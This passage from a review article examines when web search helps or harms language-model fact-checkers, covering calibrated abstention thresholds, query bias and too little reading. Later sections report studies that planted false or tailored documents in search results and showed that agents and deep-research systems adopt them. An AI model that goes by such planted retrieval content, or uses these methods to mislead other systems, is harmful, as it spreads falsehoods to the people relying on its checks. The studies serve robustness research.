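On AVeriTeC, search reduced the model's right verdicts from 51 to 24. Even if it repaired none of the 12 wrong verdicts, it must have spoiled at least 27 of the 51 right ones, so r was at least 53%. At that rate, search would lower any starting accuracy above 65%, even if it repaired every wrong verdict.

These figures may overstate the danger of searching. The study's prompts define one label as evidence "insufficient to decide". A model that receives irrelevant passages and follows this definition will choose that label even if it could have identified the claim as false without them, and the grading will count the verdict as wrong. That could account for part of the fall. A checker that is allowed to use its own knowledge when the search results are inconclusive, as SAGE's is, should show a smaller fall.

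The scores without evidence may also be inflated. Simple programs given only the wording of a claim did much better than chance, particularly on ClimateCheck, so some labels are easy to guess from how the claims are phrased. AVeriTeC's claims come from fact-checking websites, and Claude's training data may include the published verdicts. The labels are also noisy. When two Claude models reviewed 40 apparent errors, both attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label. Usmanova and colleagues advise against reading much into differences of less than about 5 points.

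Biomedical claims show the same gap between retrieved and gold evidence, but here retrieval didn't harm language models. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), language models that gave only a label scored 0.331 on the claim alone, 0.343 with abstracts retrieved from the medical database PubMed, and 0.648 with gold evidence. Retrieval hurt conventional text classifiers, which fell from 0.547 to 0.386.

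Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, found that all six models they tested checked claims better when given up to ten web pages to read. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four smaller open models on 1,738 claims from language models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. With the pages, GPT-5.1's macro-F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.71 and Sonnet 5's from 0.59 to 0.71.

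But the pages came only from vetted websites, and each set included any passage the human raters had cited. The result therefore shows how much search helps when it succeeds, while Usmanova and colleagues show the harm it does when it mostly fails. SAGE's results suggest that using a web search engine to check well-documented facts is closer to the first situation. Checking informal claims about specialised subjects is closer to the second.

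Searching can make a model more likely to answer a question that has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a mix of ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Search raised average accuracy on the ordinary questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the computation used per correct response. The study tested how models answer questions rather than how they check answers, but a checker may run into similar trouble when the question behind a candidate answer has a false premise, because the search will still return results.

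### Searching only when the checker is unsure

A system that can identify its doubtful answers can use search to check only those.

The model in the first example is right 90 times out of 100, and checking every answer lowered its accuracy to 89.6%. If a measure of doubt picks out 20 of the 100 answers, 12 right and 8 wrong, checking only those 20 repairs 4 answers and spoils 0.7 on average, so accuracy rises to 93.3%.

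The example assumes that r stays at 6% among the doubtful answers, which is optimistic. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 540 answers to reasoning problems as probably wrong, and 473 of them (87.6%) were. A second attempt, without search, corrected 58 of the wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, for a net gain of eight. At those rates of correction and spoiling, second attempts would have done more harm than good if fewer than 85.9% of the flagged answers had been wrong.

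Guo and colleagues had more success with a model that estimates how much of each answer is wrong and allows a revision only when the estimate is above the break-even point. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on 135 FinRank questions was 31.1% before any revision, 30.4% when it revised every answer, and 35.6% when it revised only the answers selected this way. The difference between revising every answer and revising selectively is only seven questions.

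Badshah and colleagues apply the idea to search in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Their system works as follows:

1. **Closed-book verdict.** The checker reads the question and the candidate answer and decides between "True" and "False" from memory.
2. **Uncertainty score.** The system reads off the probability p that the checker gave to "True" and computes the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 when the checker is evenly split, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%.
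3. **Closed-book threshold.** If the score is at or below a set limit, the system accepts the verdict and doesn't search.
4. **Search.** Otherwise, it sends the original question to a search engine and gives the checker the top three results. The checker reaches a new verdict with a new uncertainty score.
5. **Search threshold.** If the new score is at or below a separate limit, the system accepts the new verdict. If not, it abstains and leaves the case for a person.

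The score measures how uncertain the checker is between two words, but a checker can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. When a candidate answer named Steve Carell as the voice of a surfer in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, Qwen3-14B accepted it from memory as "a well-documented fact". The first search result named Johnny Depp. If the uncertainty score is low in such a case, the system skips the search that would have exposed the mistake.

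### Setting the thresholds

The thresholds therefore have to reflect how often confident verdicts are wrong. Badshah and colleagues set them on 1,000 questions for which they already know whether each candidate answer is right. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of wrong verdicts among those the system accepts, say 20%. The system then tries pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that accepts the most verdicts within that limit.

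A pair of thresholds may do well on the 1,000 questions by luck, so Badshah and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934 for estimating how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If w of m accepted verdicts are wrong, the bound at 95% confidence is the error rate at which w or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time.

Suppose a pair of thresholds accepts 100 verdicts and 13 of them are wrong. If the true error rate were 20%, a sample of 100 would contain 13 or fewer errors about 4.7% of the time. That is below 5%, so the thresholds pass, and the upper bound on the error rate is 19.9%. With 14 errors, the chance is 8.0% and the bound is about 21%, so the thresholds fail. With 100 accepted verdicts, the observed error rate therefore has to be 13% or less to support a limit of 20%. With 1,000, it could be almost 18%, because the observed rate varies less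 by chance in a larger sample.

The table shows the results at a 20% limit when Qwen3-8B checked its own answers. Coverage is the share of answers on which the system gives a verdict instead of abstaining.

| Question set | Verdicts right, closed-book | Verdicts right, with search | Coverage, closed-book only | Coverage, searching when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% |
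| NQ-Open | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA (less famous subjects) | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% |

On NQ-Open, coverage rose from 7% to 82%, mostly because 79% of all verdicts were right with search. The system had to drop only some of the doubtful ones to get below 20% errors. With an error limit of 10%, coverage was only 2%, so a user who needs a low error rate on hard questions would have to send nearly everything to a person.

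Search made the checker less certain in 14% of cases on PopQA, 20% on TriviaQA, 28% on NQ-Open and 29% on HotpotQA, often because the results were only partly relevant or conflicted with one another. The added doubt is appropriate when the checker had been confidently wrong. With the search threshold, the checker then abstains in many of these cases instead of being forced to give a verdict.

Some of the gain may not come from the evidence. Badshah and colleagues also ran the search prompt with the space for results left empty. On HotpotQA this raised coverage from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% for the full system. They report 7% as the best result without search, which overlooks this test. The empty prompt may have made the checker more likely to reject answers. As in the study by Findeis and colleagues, a change of prompt accounts for much of the tool's apparent benefit.

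None of the baselines searches for every answer, so the experiments don't show whether selective searching gives better verdicts than searching every time. Selective searching does save searches when the checker can settle a case from memory. Qwen3-14B did so in 45% of TriviaQA cases, but Qwen3-4B did so in only 9%. On HotpotQA and NQ-Open, all the checkers relied mostly on search.

### What the guarantee assumes

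The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate among accepted verdicts is within the limit. This guarantee holds only if new cases are of the same kind as those used to set the thresholds, so changing the type of question, the answering model or the checker requires new thresholds.

The search results also have to stay about as good as they were. Badshah and colleagues tested this by repeating their searches on TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. The top three pages had changed considerably, with an average overlap of 0.47 on TriviaQA and 0.40 on HotpotQA, on a scale where two shared pages out of three count as 0.5. With the old thresholds, average error rates stayed below every limit tested, and coverage moved by at most 6 points. This is encouraging for stable facts such as those in trivia questions, but it is weaker evidence for news, where the right answer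 can also change.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the system picks its thresholds after looking at the data. With 1,000 calibration questions, it can have up to a million pairs of thresholds to try. Each unsafe pair has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and choosing the pair with the highest coverage favours unsafe pairs that passed this way.

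Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and test a correction that divides the 5% by the number of pairs. The guarantee then covers the chosen pair, but coverage drops from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open at the 20% limit, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, and only from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA. The correction is much stricter than it needs to be, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers and so tend to pass or fail together. On NQ-Open, the coverage one could guarantee is between 5% and 82%, probably closer to 82%.

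The main results use the uncorrected thresholds, so they are supported by testing rather than by the proof. The average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the limit for every combination of models and question set, but this average doesn't show how many individual splits exceeded the limit.

The error rate also depends on how answers are graded. Badshah and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to compare candidate answers with reference answers. When they required an exact match instead, coverage for one pair of models on NQ-Open fell from 56% to 0% at a 15% limit.

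Finally, the limit applies to wrong "True" and wrong "False" verdicts combined. Suppose the system accepts 100 verdicts, 40 "True" and 60 "False", and 20 of them are wrong, which meets a 20% limit. If 16 of those errors are "True" verdicts, 40% of the answers the system passes as correct are wrong. Someone who shows users only the answers that pass should therefore set the limit on "True" verdicts alone.

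## Writing queries that could prove the answer wrong

The wording of a checker's query limits what the search can find. In the London Bridge example, where the candidate answer is 1894 and the correct answer is 1973, the checker could write the query in three ways.

| Query | Written from | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "present London Bridge opening year" | The question alone | Any year, including one the checker had not considered | Where the date 1894 came from |
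| "London Bridge 1894" | The candidate answer | Whether any source gives that date, and for which bridge | Pages that give 1973 and never mention 1894 |
| "London Bridge 1973" | A rival answer | Sources that contradict 1894 | The right year, if the rival is wrong too |

A keyword search engine ranks pages by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Far more pages mention London and bridges than mention 1894, so adding the year to the query pushes pages containing it towards the top. Engines that compare meanings rather than exact words have a similar tendency. A page that gives 1973 instead matches less of the query and may not appear. The checker can then count three results that mention 1894 as three sources supporting that date.

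Including a rival answer in the query biases the results in the same way. "London Bridge 1831" would return many pages about the previous bridge. A query containing the candidate answer is a poor first query, but it can still be useful because it may lead to a page about the opening of Tower Bridge in 1894, which would explain the mistake. SAGE leaves the candidate answer out of its first query, and its error about the Royal Liverpool Hospital came after a later query included the candidate's date, 2022.

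### When the request contains a wrong guess

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a wrong candidate answer affects a search. They wrote 200 small collections of short fictional documents, so that no model could know the answers in advance. In each collection, three documents supported the right author of an invented work and three supported a wrong one. The model could make eight tool calls, each of which either ran a keyword search that returned up to three results or opened a document. In one version, the user only asked who the author was, while in another the user also named the wrong author as a tentative belief and asked the model to check.

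The table shows how the wrong guess changed the searches and the final answers. The last column gives the results when Xiao and Yu also told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

| Model | Queries naming the wrong author, without and with the guess | Runs that found a document for the right author, without and with the guess | Change in accuracy from the guess (points) | Change from the added instruction (points) |
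|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% → 79% | 76.0% → 20.5% | −43.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% → 68% | 75.5% → 34.5% | −42.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0% → 15% | 75.5% → 66.0% | −34.0 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12% → 8% | 75.5% → 75.0% | −21.5 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 1% → 16% | 75.5% → 75.3% | −21.2 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% → 2% | 75.3% → 75.4% | −15.2 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 6% | 75.5% → 75.5% | +1.0 | −1.0 |
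| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% → 14% | 79.5% → 80.5% | +2.0 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% → 29% | 77.0% → 79.0% | +2.0 | not tested |

For the two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, the harm came mainly from the queries. Once they put the wrong name into most of their searches, they seldom found the documents that contradicted it. When they opened one, Sol never answered with the wrong author and Luna did so only 12% of the time. Qwen3-Next usually found these documents but opened them much less often. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax found and opened them almost as often as before and still lost accuracy, so better queries alone would not have helped them much.

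The small gains for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 could be due to chance. Opus 5 included the wrong name in 29% of its queries without any detectable harm, presumably because its other queries found the opposing documents.

A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points compared with no guess, and Luna gained the most. Luna's accuracy differed by about 74 points depending on whether the user's guess was right or wrong, which is a very poor result for a model that was asked to check.

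Instructing models to search for opposing evidence restored nearly all the accuracy Sol had lost. But it made MiniMax less accurate, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents. Instructing models instead to open at least one source for each candidate helped Luna and Sol about half as much and barely helped Qwen3-Next. These tests were exploratory, but their mixed results are a good reason to test such an instruction on a particular model before relying on it.

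The experiment probably overstates how much queries matter on the open web. Each search returned at most three documents, and exactly three supported the wrong author, so a query with the wrong name could return only those three. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found much smaller effects in a larger collection. Their system checks claims by having Llama 3.1 8B write an imaginary fact-checking passage and then searching for similar text. They told the model to write passages that supported, refuted or weighed up each of 500 claims. The supporting and refuting passages had only 42% of their combined search results in common, yet the share of each verdict moved by at most 4 percentage points from the baseline. More individual verdicts may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals.

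### The three tests in LiveBrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues more broadly that search agents, which are models that plan and run their own series of searches, mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have. The evidence comes from three tests on BrowseComp, a set of questions designed to require long browsing. All three tests concern answering questions rather than checking existing answers.

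In the first test, models answered without any tools. Each had four attempts at a question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right (pass@4). MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. Pass@4 overstates the accuracy a user would get, since the user would not know which answer to keep, but the models still produced many correct answers without searching.

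The second test used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs a subset of the questions with a fixed library of labelled documents. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool working. Average pass@4 across six models fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with the search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

For the third test, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In every model, more than half of the queries drew on information that came first from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models often failed to use it in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate of use was 24.7% for GLM-5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5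 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

### What the blocked search shows

The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% combines several effects. The library lacked supporting documents, but it still held "hard negatives", documents that look relevant but don't help to answer the question. A run with only irrelevant documents, or with an empty library, would have shown how much each contributed. Hard negatives are common on the real web too, but well-documented facts usually have at least some supporting pages there, so the test is more like searching for an obscure fact than checking one about London Bridge.

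The instructions for handling uncertainty also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain. The default search prompt, which four of the six models probably used, told them to avoid unsupported speculation and note uncertainty. A model that followed both prompts would score lower with search even if its beliefs had not changed.

The scores count a blocked run as a failure whether the model declined to answer or switched to a name from a misleading document. For a checker, these outcomes are very different. Declining is the right result when the model finds no support, because a check can end undecided, but switching to the misleading name means the search did real damage. The test is good evidence that searching can make a model miss a question it could have answered correctly from memory, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how often a checker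 would reach a wrong verdict.

### Do agents search only to confirm?

The blocked search also fits poorly with the idea that agents are attached to their first beliefs. A model that kept its guess whatever it found would have scored about the same as it did closed-book. The researchers' explanation is that agents depend on finding support for a guess and don't return to it when the support is missing. Xiao and Yu found a different fault in the GPT-5.6 models, which adopted a wrong guess after searching for it.

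Where a query comes from doesn't show what it is for. If an answer gives the date as 1894 but the checker remembers 1973, a search for "London Bridge 1973" comes from the checker's own reasoning, yet it could still prove the answer wrong.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents had sent to one research search service. On average, 54% of the words that an agent added to a query had already appeared in text returned earlier in the session. This suggests that agents follow leads from their results more than the *LiveBrowseComp* figure implies. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a model may think of a name before seeing it in a search result, or share common words with a page by chance.

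*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked directly for agents fixing on one wrong answer and also found that they rarely did. The study ran OpenAI's o3 on 300 BrowseComp questions in four search systems. Only 6.7% to 9.7% of runs spent half or more of their queries on a single wrong candidate, whereas 34% to 59% contained queries too vague to narrow the search. In the two highest-scoring systems, the right answer turned up during 26% and 31% of runs without the model using it. Like the low rates of evidence use in *LiveBrowseComp*, this suggests that agents fail to notice what a search has found.

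*LiveBrowseComp* provides further evidence against the strong form of the claim. Its benchmark has 335 questions that depend on little-known facts published in the previous 90 days, and every model tested got fewer than 2% right without search. With search, average accuracy over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. These scores are 14 to 36 points lower than the same models' scores on BrowseComp, so prior knowledge had been helping them there. But human searchers solved only 31% of the new questions, and models that could only confirm their memories would have scored close to zero.

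### When confirming is part of the job

Someone trying to discover an answer may waste effort by testing one guess after another, but a checker's task is to test a guess it has been given. A search that confirms a correct answer is successful as long as it would have exposed a wrong one.

Psychologists have studied this distinction since 1960, when Peter Wason asked people to find a hidden rule that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed. They could propose other triples and be told whether each one fit. The true rule was any three ascending numbers, so someone who suspected "even numbers in ascending order" and tried 8, 10, 12 would be told "yes" and learn little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would show that the numbers didn't have to be even.

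In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar task, without web search. Most of the triples the models tried fitted their current guess. Two prompts that encouraged them to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate of six models in reasoning mode from 42% to 56%. The prompts were less reliable for models without that mode, and one prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10%.

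But a test that fits the guess can still refute it. If the true rule were "ascending numbers below 10", then 8, 10, 12 would have gotten a "no". Similarly, searching "London Bridge 1894" can refute the candidate answer if the results show that the date belongs to Tower Bridge. However, web search seldom returns a clear "no". It returns the best matches, and a checker that sees only those may never learn about a page that contradicts them.

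### Stopping before reading anything

A good query is also of little use if the model ignores the results. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied wrong answers that followed a search but little or no reading. Their agents could search for five short snippets at a time and open the full passages. The task was to answer questions that require joining several facts, so the rates below may not carry over to checking. Roh and Han divided these failures into three kinds:

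- in a no-read failure, the agent answered without opening any passage;
- in a snippet-only failure, a name in the answer appeared in the snippets but in none of the passages the agent opened;
- in a low-evidence failure, the opened passages contained fewer than 80% of the names in the question.

The table gives the rates for GPT-5-mini as shares of all questions, including those it answered correctly. The table also shows the effect of a rule that rejected any answer until the agent had opened at least one passage.

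| GPT-5-mini | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds, minimal reasoning | 13.3% | 22.1% | 57.0% |
| No-read failures alone, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 15.4% | 51.5% |
| All three kinds, medium reasoning | 4.5% | 5.7% | 21.7% |
| Effect of forced reading, minimal reasoning | +3.2 points | +5.3 points | +9.4 points |
| Effect of forced reading, medium reasoning | 0 points | −7 points | −4 points |

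Of the 3,807 wrong answers in the main experiments, about half showed only too little reading, about a fifth showed only a mistake made after the agent had opened at least one relevant passage, and 11% to 13% showed both. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the first group because MuSiQue lacked the labels needed to identify relevant passages.

An agent can sometimes answer correctly without reading the passages its search finds. SAGE reached good verdicts from snippets alone, and GPT-5-mini was right on 58.1% of the HotpotQA questions where it skipped reading. Its instructions allowed it to answer from a snippet that contained the exact answer. But when Roh and Han made the agent read on those same questions, accuracy rose by 14.9 points. In the two question sets with labels, 94% of the forced reads opened a passage with supporting evidence, so the search had already found useful material.

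Forced reading did not help at medium reasoning, where the agent usually read without being told to. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the extra steps raised the share of runs that hit the ten-round limit from 15% to 35%. The medium-reasoning tests of forced reading used only 100 questions per set, so the exact losses are uncertain.

When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget for hidden reasoning before it acted, it answered more questions without opening a passage, and its accuracy fell. The share of questions it answered this way rose by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue.

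### Rules for queries

These experiments support a few working rules, although nobody has tested them together as a procedure for checking:

1. Write the first query from the question alone. The safest way is to use a separate model call that never sees the candidate answer.
2. Before the next query, have the checker write down what finding would make the candidate answer wrong, then search for it. For 1894, that could be an official history of the present bridge or another bridge that opened that year.
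3. Take rival answers from the search results where possible, because a rival from memory may come from the same confusion as the candidate.
4. Search for the candidate and its main rival in the same wording, and compare what the sources state about each. The number of results is not evidence, because the query helped to select them.
5. Open at least one page that bears on the question before giving a verdict, and leave enough steps in the budget to do so.
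6. If the searches find nothing for or against the answer, record the case as undecided.

### Signs in the log

A log of queries, results and opened pages can show that a checker looked only for confirmation. The clearest sign is a candidate answer that appears in the first query and most of the later ones. Yen and colleagues use a threshold of half or more of the queries on one candidate. That is a reasonable point to look closer, though a checker will reach it more often than an agent that starts without an answer. It is more worrying if a result gives a different answer and the next query doesn't follow it up, or if the checker reaches its verdict without opening a page.

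Repeated queries are weak evidence that an agent is stuck. In the sessions that Ning and colleagues labelled, 32% of follow-up queries nearly repeated the previous one and returned mostly the same documents. We can't tell from the logs whether the agent was stuck or checking carefully, because they don't record whether it eventually succeeded.

When the log is ambiguous, one can run the check again with a different candidate answer, as Xiao and Yu did. A sound search for the opening year of London Bridge should find 1973 whether the candidate is 1894 or 1831. If each run finds pages that match its own candidate and accepts that candidate, the queries are determining the verdict.

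## Pages that state something false

A checker that writes good queries and opens the pages it finds still has to choose which pages to rely on. In the London Bridge example, the travel blog gives 1894 explicitly, while the evidence for 1973 may be spread over a history of the bridge and a report of its opening ceremony. The checker may rely on the false page because it ranks first, because it states its answer more directly than the true pages do, or because other pages have copied it. True pages about the wrong bridge can also mislead a checker, but they require different remedies.

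### One false article at the top of the results

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional internets, with thousands of linked articles, to measure how a single false article affects a search. They gave 43% of the websites low credibility, so false claims were already common. They dropped every question that a strong model could answer without tools, which left 587. Each model answered each question ten times with ordinary search and ten times with a false article, written to fit the question, placed first in the results of its first search. The true articles remained available, and the models could search and read practically without limit.

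| Model | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, false article first | Tool calls, ordinary search | Tool calls, false article first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The questions were fair. People who answered a small sample from one of the worlds scored 98% with ordinary search and 93% with the false article.

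The models searched barely more when the false article was present, even though it contradicted other articles they could access. More searching would not always have helped. GPT-5 made 162 tool calls on one question about the order of some regulations and still got the order wrong.

Stated confidence gave little warning of wrong answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened from 30 to 64 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell only from about 95% to 82%.

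The experiment tested how models answer questions about invented facts, not how they check answers. A checker that already knows something about London Bridge can compare the blog with what it knows, so it should do better than the models in the experiment.

### Does rank matter?

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models treat the first result as the strongest evidence. But they tested their article only as the first result, so they can't separate the effect of its rank from the effect of its content, which they had tailored to the question.

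In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of false documents in the search results of deep-research systems, which run many searches and then write a long report. They ran two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models on 100 research tasks. For each task, they invented a false conclusion, produced documents supporting it, and counted the reports that adopted it. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did when a single one was among the search results.

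The documents' position in the search results made almost no difference. The systems adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first and in 64.5% when they came last. This suggests that much of the damage in the synthetic web came from how well the false article fitted the question. The lists normally had only about ten results, however, so the finding doesn't show that a page far down a longer list would do as much harm.

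The timing of the false documents mattered much more. Adoption averaged 40.5% when they appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared during the research, and 85.5% when they appeared in the last search before the system wrote its report. If a false page appears early, the system may still find evidence against it. When a page found in the final round changes a checker's conclusion, it is worth running one more search before the verdict.

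Extra documents did little to raise average adoption, which peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. Google's Gemini Deep Research was an exception, with adoption rising from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

### A plain statement against scattered records

*DRNoise* (2026) tests the effect of a page that states a false answer directly. In one of its 100 tasks, a model must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the model has to combine a list of supplier codes with certificate dates and delivery times. A second set of records, from the accounts department and the gate, leads to the same answer. The researchers then add one short trade-press review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions.

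This one document lowered the accuracy of all four models that had done well without it:

| Model | Without the false document | With the false document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

These are averages over three runs. On tasks that a model had solved without the false document, it switched to that document's answer in 73% to 98% of cases. The tasks again involve finding an answer rather than checking one, but a checker confirming a supplier's name would need the same records.

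To find out why GPT-5.4 failed, the researchers changed what it had to work with. The results below come from single runs.

| Evidence available to GPT-5.4 | False document present | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Records it had to find by searching | No | 81 |
| Records it had to find by searching | Yes | 12 |
| The same, but with a report that states the true answer in place of one set of records | Yes | 63 |
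| All the records supplied in full, no searching | No | 100 |
| All the records supplied in full, no searching | Yes | 91 |

The rise from 12 to 63 came from having a true page state its answer as directly as the false one. GPT-5.4 recovered most of its losses, but it still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved.

GPT-5.4 scored 91 when given all the records along with the false document, so it could usually weigh the evidence correctly when it had all of it. In the search condition, 68 tasks went from the right answer to the false one. Since the model failed only nine tasks when given all the records, it must have solved at least 59 of those 68 in that condition. Most of the errors therefore arose while it was gathering evidence. With the false document present, the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the model retrieved a complete set of records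 on only 16 tasks, down from 45. It was searching in the right place, since it found at least one true record every time, but it stopped too early.

In 10 of the 68 tasks, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer even after retrieving a complete set of records. In another supplier task, its searches returned a delivery record showing that a shipment from the supplier in the false answer was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The record came up again two searches later, but the model still named that supplier. Supplying everything at once also means the model doesn't have to decide when to stop searching, so the figure of 91 probably overstates how well it weighs evidence that it collects piece by piece.

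The researchers show with a simple model how an agent can be perfect without the false page and still fail with it. Suppose that refuting the page takes *m* more searches, and that the agent, having seen the page, stops with probability *s* before each one. If it accepts the page's answer whenever it stops early, then:

chance of accepting the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of five searches, it accepts the false answer 67% of the time. Raising the maximum number of searches doesn't help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit.

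### Fact-checking with misleading posts

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, tested fact-checking itself, using material not written for an experiment. Their benchmark, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, about half of them true according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The evidence is 16,331 documents from Reddit.

To sort the posts, GPT-4 judged each claim with one post at a time as its only evidence. A post counted as misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict, supporting if it reached the right one, and unrelated if GPT-4 found the post irrelevant. About 11% of the posts were misleading, 16% supporting and 73% unrelated.

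| Model | No posts | Top post from search | Top five posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |

All eight models in the study did worse with retrieved posts than without any, by 0.5 to 12.2 points, although the prompt warned them that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. Scores in the last column are low partly because it contains only posts selected for having already fooled GPT-4. The column also shows that these posts fooled the other models.

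Misleading posts explain only part of the harm. When a further test gave the models posts of all three kinds, Claude's accuracy fell by 22 points, to 52.6%. If 11% of those posts were misleading and Claude scored 36% on them, they would account for only about 4 of the 22 points. Unrelated posts probably caused much of the remaining drop, as irrelevant passages did in the fact-checking tests by Usmanova and colleagues. The grading also counted any reply other than the two permitted verdicts as wrong, which penalises a model that declines to decide.

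A collection of only Reddit posts is close to the worst case for a checker, since an ordinary web search would also return official records and news reports. People still handled it better than the checker did. In a small study with 64 claims, two participants with little political knowledge improved when they saw the posts, and two experts did about equally well with and without them.

### Recognising a false document and using it anyway

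Zhu and colleagues also had five models with search tools check their false documents one at a time. They kept a document only if all five models classified it as misleading. Otherwise they had it rewritten and checked again. After a manual screening, 5,933 documents remained.

Search-guided checking recognised every document in the collection as misleading, but only because the researchers had removed or rewritten the ones it missed. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many first drafts got past the checkers. It would also require knowing how many true documents they wrongly flagged, since a checker that called everything misleading would have got a perfect score on this test.

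Three of the five models also powered the deep-research systems, where they adopted the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of reports under the study's standard settings, even though they had classified the same documents as misleading when that was their only task.

Part of the difference may come from what they could find. The researchers never published the false documents, so a search of the public web would find no support for them, while the research systems searched a collection that contained them. Some of the false conclusions described things that don't exist, such as a new feature in a chemistry program. Few true pages will state that a feature doesn't exist, so a checker has to notice that nobody else mentions it. It seems sensible to use another search engine or the original records to check any page that the verdict depends on.

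### Copies of one error

Five pages that give the year as 1894 are only one source if four of them copied the first. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines two pages as independent if they rest on separate interviews, measurements or datasets. A reprint, a paraphrase and an article based on the same press release count as one source because they share an "evidence root".

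Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is higher, because the sample left out many of the matching copies.

They then asked four models to judge claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted as true.

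| Checker | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

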